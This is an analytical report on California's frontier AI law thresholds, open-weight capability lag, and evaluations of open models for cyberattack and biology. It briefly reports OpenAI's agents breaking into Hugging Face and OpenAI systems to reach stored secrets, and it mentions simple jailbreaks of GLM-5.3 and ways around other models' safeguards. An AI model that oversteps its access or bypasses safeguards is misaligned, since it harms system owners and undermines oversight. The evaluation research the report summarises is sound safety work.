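| Technique | Gain on the test studied | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
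|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 times | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Having it work step by step | Over 9 times | None | 10 times |
| Rating 100 candidate solutions and submitting the best | Over 26 times | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that plans, remembers and retries | Over 10 times | None | About 80 times |

Most of the techniques studied had gains above 5, meaning they helped as much as using more than five times the training compute would. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. The gains are specific to each test, so a gain of 20 from learning to use a calculator does not carry over to writing. But on the right task, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26, while its training compute under the law would hardly change. The state laws count compute used in training,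 but not the compute a user uses to generate answers.

Multiplying a current model's compute by these gains would overstate how much a user could improve it. Developers now teach models to reason step by step and use tools during training, so most of the improvement is already in the weights that users download. Wallace and colleagues tried several additional techniques to improve gpt-oss's hacking skills, including having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, and none added more than four percentage points.

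Repeated attempts work well on some tasks and badly on others. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But a model that lacks a needed skill tends to fail in the same way every time. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example when searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

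Cheap models in a good scaffold have done best at searching code for flaws. In *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), the security company AISLE tested this with 95 real flaws that its own AI system had found in eight software projects, including OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. AISLE gave ten cheap models the vulnerable code without saying what was wrong with it. Each model examined every case four times, and a scaffold made it review its own findings. A larger model then checked whether the findings identified the right flaw.

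The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62. Using different models worked better than running one repeatedly. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, or 94 cents per flaw, while four passes by the best model found 65 for $128.

This is an impressive result for the price, but Simecek and colleagues made the task easier by telling the models which files to examine. A real searcher would have to find those files among thousands. The typical model found 31% of the flaws in C, the language of much basic internet software, compared with 81% of those in JavaScript. The models also reported three to four findings for every known flaw they rediscovered, and a person would have to check each one. AISLE did not give the most capable models the same test, so the results don't show that small models match them.

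Finding a flaw is also easier than proving that it is real. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tested twelve set-ups of open-weight models on ten known flaws, running each set-up three times per flaw. The models were small enough for an organisation to run itself. In almost all of the 360 runs, the model correctly named the faulty function and the missing check. Many runs still failed because the model could not construct the exact input needed to trigger the flaw, or did not learn from a rejected attempt. The experimenters expected better feedback from the scaffold to help about as much as a larger model.

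The scaffold also affects the price. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), running one security challenge cost between 4 and 88 cents, depending on which of four scaffolds the experimenters used. Figures like these cover only model use, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that such prices leave out the operator's labour, the work of obtaining computing and the difficulty of gaining access to a target. A price of a dollar per flaw found in code therefore covers only part of what an attack requires.

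### Two readings of California's counting rule

The copy of SB 53 on the legal site Counsel Stack includes the original training run and any "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" in the computing that counts towards the threshold. Future of Privacy Forum describes the count as cumulative, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes it in much the same way. But if one company trained the model and another modified it, a cumulative total doesn't determine which of them is a frontier developer.

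Suppose a ten-person firm with $3 million in revenue fine-tunes a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The model uses 100 billion parameters per token, so fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP and costs about $1,100 at the October price for H100s. The firm then offers the modified model for sale.

| | If all computing in the model counts | If only the firm's own computing counts |
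|---|---|---|
| Firm's total | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 6 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Status | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| Transparency report | Short version, by the time of release | None |
| Serious incidents | Must report them to the state | No duty |
| Safety framework | None, because revenue is too low | None |
| Civil penalties | None, because revenue is too low | None |

The definition of a frontier developer favours the firm, because it covers a person who has trained a frontier model only if "the person has used, or intends to use" at least as much computing as the threshold. Those words would add almost nothing if the original developer's computing counted towards the firm's total. The rule on modifications still makes sense if that computing is excluded, because developers often build on their own earlier models, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

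The opposing argument is that the rule refers to "a preceding foundation model" without specifying whose, and that the firm is naturally the developer of its modified version. The law also requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The commentary *More on SB 53* criticizes the bill for not making clear what happens when an unaffiliated company modifies a model.

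Both readings have awkward results. If all computing counts, a hobbyist who spends $50 on fine-tuning becomes a frontier developer. Hobbyists and small firms would have only light duties because their revenue is low, but a retailer with $2 billion in sales could become a large frontier developer, with full duties, by spending $1,100 to adapt a model for its customer service.

If only a company's own computing counts toward the threshold, two companies can build a frontier model between them without either being a frontier developer. One could train a base model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and publish it, and an unrelated company could train it further with another 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The finished model would exceed the threshold, but neither company would have used enough computing to be covered.

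California's earlier bill, SB 1047, avoided the first problem with a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a modified version of such a model counted as a new one only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That much compute would cost about $57 million at the October price, so the ten-person firm would have been far below the threshold. The fine-tuning threshold would not have applied to the two companies that build a model together, because their base model was too small to be covered. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

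The question is not yet urgent for most open-weight models, since training DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 took less than a tenth of 10^26 FLOP each. It could already matter for customers who pay a leading company to fine-tune one of its larger closed models.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights needs no training budget, and may get a closed model better than any whose weights have been published. Theft yields the model itself, whereas distillation trains another model on its answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies attributed distillation to six Chinese companies. There seems to be no confirmed public case of weights being stolen from a leading developer, but people with permission to use weights have leaked them. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, about a week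 after the company began sharing it with researchers. When Anthropic strengthened its protection of weights in May 2025, it did not claim to be able to stop a state programme aimed specifically at it. More recently, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face and also got into OpenAI's systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets (usually passwords and access keys), according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). The breach does not prove that an outsider could have taken the weights, but a thief would look for such keys. The weights of a start-up with little revenue would be as useful to a thief as those of an equally capable large developer, but California does not require the start-up to explain how it protects them.

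## How far these models trail the frontier in general ability, cyberattack and biology

On 4 November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model so far. Anthropic had released an equally capable closed model 64 days earlier. That delay is the capability lag, the time a group of models (here, open-weight models) takes to match a score after another model first reaches it. Researchers usually measure the lag for open-weight models rather than for models from low-revenue developers. The two groups overlapped heavily in 2026, because start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai made most of the leading open-weight models.

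### How to compute a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, got the 64 days from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The calculation is a subtraction:

lag at release = date the weights became public − date of the first closed model with at least the same score

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, and Raschka put Kimi's lag on that date at 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release, so estimates made a month apart can differ even if they use the same index.

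The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks before anyone could download it, so counting from the first sale would shorten its lag by two weeks. Unreleased models can have a larger effect. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI kept GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Chinese companies also hold models back for testing, so the true lag is longer than the public one only if developers of closed models wait longer.

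Lag in days is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. Kimi scored 14 points more than Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, and their lags on 3 December differed by 84 days. Kimi's own lag was 93 days, but it scored 31 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model.

Nobody knows yet when an open model will match Fable 5.2. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes this question from how long past gaps lasted before an open model closed them, which is what a lag measures. The present gap could last longer or shorter than those did.

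### Estimates for general ability

Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average. When Epoch AI repeated the measurement in May 2026, the average since January was four months. Both figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests by a method called item response theory. The method estimates a difficulty d for each task and an ability a for each model, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. CAISI uses the same approach, on a scale where

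chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a) / 400))

A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, so a model that solved half of the tasks at a given level of difficulty would then solve 91% of them.

Small errors in the scores can change the estimated lag by months. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Its confidence interval runs from below GPT-5's score to above that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. The intervals for other models are skewed in the same direction, so part of the error probably cancels out in a comparison. Even so, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%.

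The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and recorded when a closed model and then an open one first reached each score threshold, with thresholds usually five percentage points apart. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. The lag is probably shorter on public questions because developers train models on them, by accident or on purpose, or on very similar ones.

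CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. They are percentages, and the comparison is with Mythos Preview.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Public | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7 | 80.1 |

Both models score close to the maximum in mathematics, so the test can no longer separate them. PortBench is harder as well as private, and its difficulty may explain some of the larger gap there. But Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test of its own.

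The lag of eight to ten months measured on private benchmarks may be too high. Private testers often use outside companies to host open models, and faulty hosting can lower those models' scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have inflated its models' scores. Given these biases, I think the lag on unfamiliar work is probably between the public and private figures.

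Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete. The nonprofit METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In Mozilla's fit to these data, closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do, and the length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore

5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

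These figures are less precise than they look, because METR has tested few recent open models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* noted that the last Chinese model METR had tested by then was Kimi K2, in November 2025. It could manage tasks of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

The lag also varies by skill. Open models are about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In Mozilla's survey, Kimi K3 leads a ranking for website design but clearly trails in professional office work.

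| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Combined index, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
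| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Combined index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

These estimates don't make clear whether the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Raschka's figures suggest that it has shrunk, from 130 days at release for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The LessWrong analysis predates both Kimi models, and it counts every score level that an open model passes, so a single release can close several gaps of different ages.

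### Ergo and the revenue test

Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. On 3 December, Raschka estimated that Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier. Amazon's annual revenue is more than $600 billion, over a thousand times the states' revenue threshold. If Amazon used more than 10^26 FLOP to train Ergo, it is a large frontier developer and has the full duties, even though anyone can download the model.

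Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, has billions in capital but no sales and no published weights. If it has a model at least as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro, these lags would not reflect it. The lags therefore give only a lower limit on what low-revenue developers can do. They also show that revenue is a poor guide to ability within the open-weight group, since Moonshot's model is about three months closer to the frontier than Amazon's, even though Amazon has more revenue.

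### Cyberattack

Governments have tested open models more thoroughly for cyberattack than for any other dangerous capability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that the leading open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or analysing software without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The second was a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. The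 main range, called The Last Ones, simulates a company with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

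Open models did worse on the long attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. It treats this result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer cyber ranges than short tasks. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so a determined user might get somewhat better results.

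The open models were much cheaper than the Claude models. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Claude attempt, an attacker could make 71 with V4-Pro, but the extra attempts would help little if V4-Pro got stuck at the same step every time.

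CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. GLM-5.2 was far behind the closed models released in the meantime. On ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, it scored 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

Kimi K3 did better a month later. In the joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never gained full control of the targeted program, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best closed models reached step 28.5. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable in long attacks than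 earlier open models.

Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April, which makes the lag three months by this measure. But the two most reliable closed models complete it in six or seven attempts out of ten, and no open model in these tests came close. The lag will be shorter when measured by first success than by regular success, and one success is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

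Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranks it as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that it can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could four months earlier. This four-month lag is compatible with the 6-7 months in Lee and Barry's title, because a model can acquire an ability and still use it less reliably than the model that had it first. As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in stressing the danger of Z.ai's models, but CAISI also described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

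Closed models have since solved a harder cyber range. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as having stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. Both of these OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. UK AISI reported no results for open-weight models on this range, so it is still unknown how far they lag at this level of attack.

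### Epoch AI's browser test

Ranges and benchmarks are artificial, but Epoch AI tried GLM-5.3 on current versions of Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw, the corrected code becomes public before the update reaches users, so attackers can study the fix in the meantime. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) asked whether an open-weight model could take advantage of this delay.

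The experiment ran offline, with only the information available when each version came out, and gave the model up to 48 hours per version. An attack succeeded if it could read a file on the computer of anyone who opened a certain web page. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No company that hosted the model blocked the work.

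The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the target. That is at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker would need only some of what the researchers built, but would also need people able to set it up. Epoch AI spent about $100,000 more on similar attempts against Chrome, all of which failed. Ament and colleagues think that better instructions or a stronger open model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, might succeed.

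In a different test, Anthropic had Mythos Preview attack 18 recently fixed Firefox flaws, and it succeeded with eight. The two results can't be used to measure a lag, because Epoch AI counted browser versions, each with several fixes to choose from, while Anthropic counted individual fixes.

### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI could not finish the cyber comparison. Refusals are a general problem for outside testers because they look like failures in the results, so a closed model with strong safeguards can appear less capable than it is. Governments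 avoid this by testing versions with some of the safeguards turned off, which most nonprofits can't obtain.

When CAISI asked models sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. This test measures only whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, so a model that gave detailed but wrong instructions could score the same as one that gave correct ones. CAISI tested accuracy only on general science questions. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level questions, which is within the leading closed models' range of 91% to 95%. On harder olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, it scored 74.5%, while the closed models scored 79% to 83%.

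So open models are close behind in scientific knowledge, and OpenAI's tests of a fine-tuned gpt-oss a year earlier also suggested this. None of these results shows how many months behind open models are in dangerous biology, as the cyber figures do for cyberattack, and UK AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields.

### From test scores to real harm

Written questions don't test the hardest part of laboratory work, which is carrying it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use leading AI models of mid-2025 and the internet, while the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five (6.6%)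 in the other group.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. If AI doubled the completion rate, we would expect about ten people to finish with it and five without, and chance alone produces a difference of that size fairly often. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit to novices from those models, but little evidence about their effect on trained biologists.

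Novices can now download models that are better, at least in general ability, than the ones in the trial. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of mid-2025, scores 147.3 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed that in April 2026 with 151.6, and Moonshot has since released two stronger models. A new trial would be needed to show whether the newer models help novices more.

The gap between test performance and real harm is smaller in cyberattack, because the model can carry out much of the work itself, but it is still considerable. The Last Ones test has no defenders watching the network, does not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, contains an attack route that its designers planted, and starts the attacker inside the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access. Many real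 organisations fit that description, but a bank or a power company with a security team does not.

Actual damage is hard to attribute. In October 2026, serious flaws in widely used software became public in a wave that some called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were repairing flaws. A rise in known flaws can mean that attackers are finding more of them, that defenders are, or both.

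### Whether lag or absolute level matters

Kimi K3 is months behind the best closed model, but it can complete the simulated attack at least some of the time. That lag doesn't protect a small company with an outdated network, because the company's risk depends on the model's absolute capability. The lag matters to defenders who can use the better models in the meantime. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Those organisations had about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared.

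This head start protects users only if fixes reach them. In the Firefox test, the attacker worked from the published fix, so a longer lag between open and closed models would not have protected someone whose browser had not yet updated. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to develop an attack. Ament and colleagues recommend delivering fixes faster, or keeping them private until they are ready to go out.

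Lags also leave out how easily a user can get a model to help with an attack. CAISI tested the closed models without the outer layer of safeguards that their public versions have. An attacker may therefore find an unguarded model four months behind the frontier more useful than a guarded one at the frontier. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to develop an attack when the request was framed as a technical task. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and the same methods never worked on the protected Claude models. Some other closed models are less resistant. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though their developers can still fix those weaknesses.

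Defences against biological weapons improve slowly, so a model's absolute capability is a better guide to the danger than its distance behind the frontier. Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards in May 2025, scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index. Less than six months later, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, which scores 145.6. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twenty-fourth of the American threshold, so the state laws would not have covered it whatever Moonshot's revenue. The index mainly reflects reasoning, mathematics and programming, so Kimi K2 Thinking may have less knowledge of biology than Opus 4 despite its higher score.

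## Forecasts of how often capable models fall outside the revenue tests

No one seems to have published a forecast of how many highly capable models will come from developers below the $500 million revenue threshold. Forecasters have projected how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP and when open-weight models will catch up with closed ones, and company accounts show how quickly AI developers pass that threshold. This evidence allows a rough estimate, although each source measures something slightly different.

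### Models above the compute threshold

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A notable model is one that is state of the art, highly cited, very expensive, widely used or historically important. The projection starts with the largest training run of each year:

compute of the largest run = spending on chips × useful FLOP per second per dollar × length of the run

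It then assumes that the year's other models follow roughly the pattern seen since 2010, with a few close to the largest run and many far below it. It draws models at random from that pattern and counts those above the threshold. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold each year, while the number of notable models grows by 18% and the number within a factor of ten of the largest run grows by 11%. Two other scenarios use plausible extremes.

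| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion | 3 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion | 11 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion | 56 |

Other researchers used the same data and a similar method to forecast 45 to 148 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. This roughly agrees with Epoch AI's median forecast of 80 at the start of that year, which is expected because both forecasts use the same data.

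Only three models are known to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, whereas the median projection was 10 by the start of 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries and mostly stops in mid-2025. Two of them, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, though Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 speculative. The third model is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, which was still the largest run Epoch AI knew of in September 2026.

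Part of the shortfall is probably real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less computing to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. A pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and training models to reason gave similar gains with much less computing. Chip supply has also grown more slowly than the largest training run in the projection. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

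Secrecy probably explains the rest. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a capital cost of $35 billion. That cost is already more than the conservative scenario allows for a single cluster in 2030, though it probably includes buildings as well as chips. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, the site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Companies with such sites have little reason to stay below 10^26, and they rarely publish how much computing they use.

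Outsiders can't always tell whether a model is above the 10^26 threshold. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that analysts thought a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. But Epoch AI estimates GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of that year, at 6.4 × 10^25, based on the model's test scores. Such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true figure could easily be above the threshold.

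Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 started from V3, but California requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The number of releases that carry legal duties could therefore be several times the number of training runs.

None of these projections covers who will train the models. Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as a priority for future work. Its scenarios do suggest that the mix of developers will change. In 2025 a run of 10^26 FLOP was among the largest in the world, but by 2030 it would be average for a notable model. Epoch AI expects chips to deliver about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. If rental prices followed, the run that cost $190 million in October 2026 would cost about $80 million at the start of 2030. Dozens of start-ups have raised more than that. The Center for Data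 Innovation objects that a threshold set for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. As it covers more systems, more of their developers will probably be small ones that only the revenue test exempts from the full duties.

### The prediction for 3 December 2026

Open-weight models provide a second way to estimate how soon low-revenue developers reach a new level of ability, because low-revenue companies like Moonshot and Z.ai make most of the best ones. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) measured how many months the best open models trailed the best closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The gap had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. In June 2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the gap, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026.

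Dborin made the forecast partly as a joke and then presented evidence against it. The same calculation on 18 separate benchmarks gave an average gap of just under five months, with almost no trend. The gap in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks. The headline index was therefore a poor guide to how the gap was changing in most skills.

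Raschka's measurement of 93 days is for 3 December itself. It used a different index by the same company, so it doesn't test the prediction exactly, but no open model had caught up by then. The result, about three months, falls between the two forecasts and is somewhat closer to the flat average of five months.

A trend line through a few releases depends heavily on where it starts. Raschka gives the lag at release for several open models, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The next table shows the trend from each of three earlier models to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026.

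| Starting point | Lag at release | Date the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 71 days | Autumn 2047 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days | July 2028 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days | May 2027 |

All three lines use the same measure and end at the same model, but their dates differ by up to 20 years. Dborin had more data points but the same problem choosing a benchmark.

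There is also reason to doubt that the lag would shrink steadily to zero. Developers of open models save money by copying published methods and training on the answers of closed models, but both help less as these developers approach the leader. A straight-line projection doesn't account for this. At least for general ability, a lag of three to five months is a better working assumption for 2027 than a continued fall or a sudden tie. Estimates of the lag in cyberattack ability are somewhat longer.

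### How often leading developers had low revenue

The base rate here is the share of developers of the best models in each year from 2022 to 2026 that had $500 million or less in revenue the year before.

This requires a definition of "best". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. The table uses that one-year limit for near-leading developers. Developers count as leading in a given year if they released a model that year that set a new standard among public models.

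| Year | Leading, low revenue | Leading, high revenue | Near-leading, low revenue | Near-leading, high revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI | None | None | None |
| 2023 | OpenAI | None | Anthropic | Google |
| 2024 | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek* | Google, Meta |
| 2025 | xAI* | Google, OpenAI | Anthropic, Moonshot, DeepSeek* | None |
| 2026 | None | OpenAI, Anthropic | Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek* | Google, SpaceX, Amazon |

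An asterisk marks a developer that could have high revenue once the law counts its affiliates' revenue. xAI almost certainly does. Digital Applied (2026), citing SpaceX's prospectus, gives revenue of $2.62 billion in 2024 for the business that now combines xAI and X. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) puts it at $3.2 billion in 2025. Whether DeepSeek does depends on the fees of its founder's hedge fund, which are much less certain, especially for the earlier years.

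Some of the other revenues are also estimates. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek has published its annual sales, but their run rates in autumn 2026 make it very unlikely that either sold more than $500 million in 2025. For OpenAI in 2022, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives $200 million, compared with the $28 million reported elsewhere. The higher figure matches OpenAI's own forecast for 2023, so it may be for the wrong year, but using it would not change the table.

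Each of the 23 entries covers one developer in one year. Eight had low revenue, four more had low revenue unless their affiliates' revenue is counted, and 11 had high revenue. The base rate of low revenue is therefore between 35% and 52%.

Low revenue became much less common among the leading entries over the period that average covers. From 2022 to 2024, three of the four leading entries had low revenue. In 2025 and 2026, none of the five did, if the revenue of xAI's affiliates is included. Epoch AI's capabilities index had six successive top scores between November 2025 and June 2026, one from Google, four from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. All three companies had passed the revenue threshold long before. Low revenue remained common among near-leading developers, but all the low-revenue examples in the table for 2026 were Chinese.

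These percentages depend on which companies are included. Adding Alibaba and ByteDance would lower the low-revenue share, and adding MiniMax would raise it. The table excludes Inflection because its last model, released a year after GPT-4, fell slightly short of it. The table also excludes laboratories that have released nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, because outsiders can't judge their models.

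The entries are not independent either. OpenAI and Anthropic account for nine of the 23, and a company that is exempt one year is more likely to be exempt the next. The base rate therefore describes a handful of companies, and an ordinary confidence interval around it would be too narrow.

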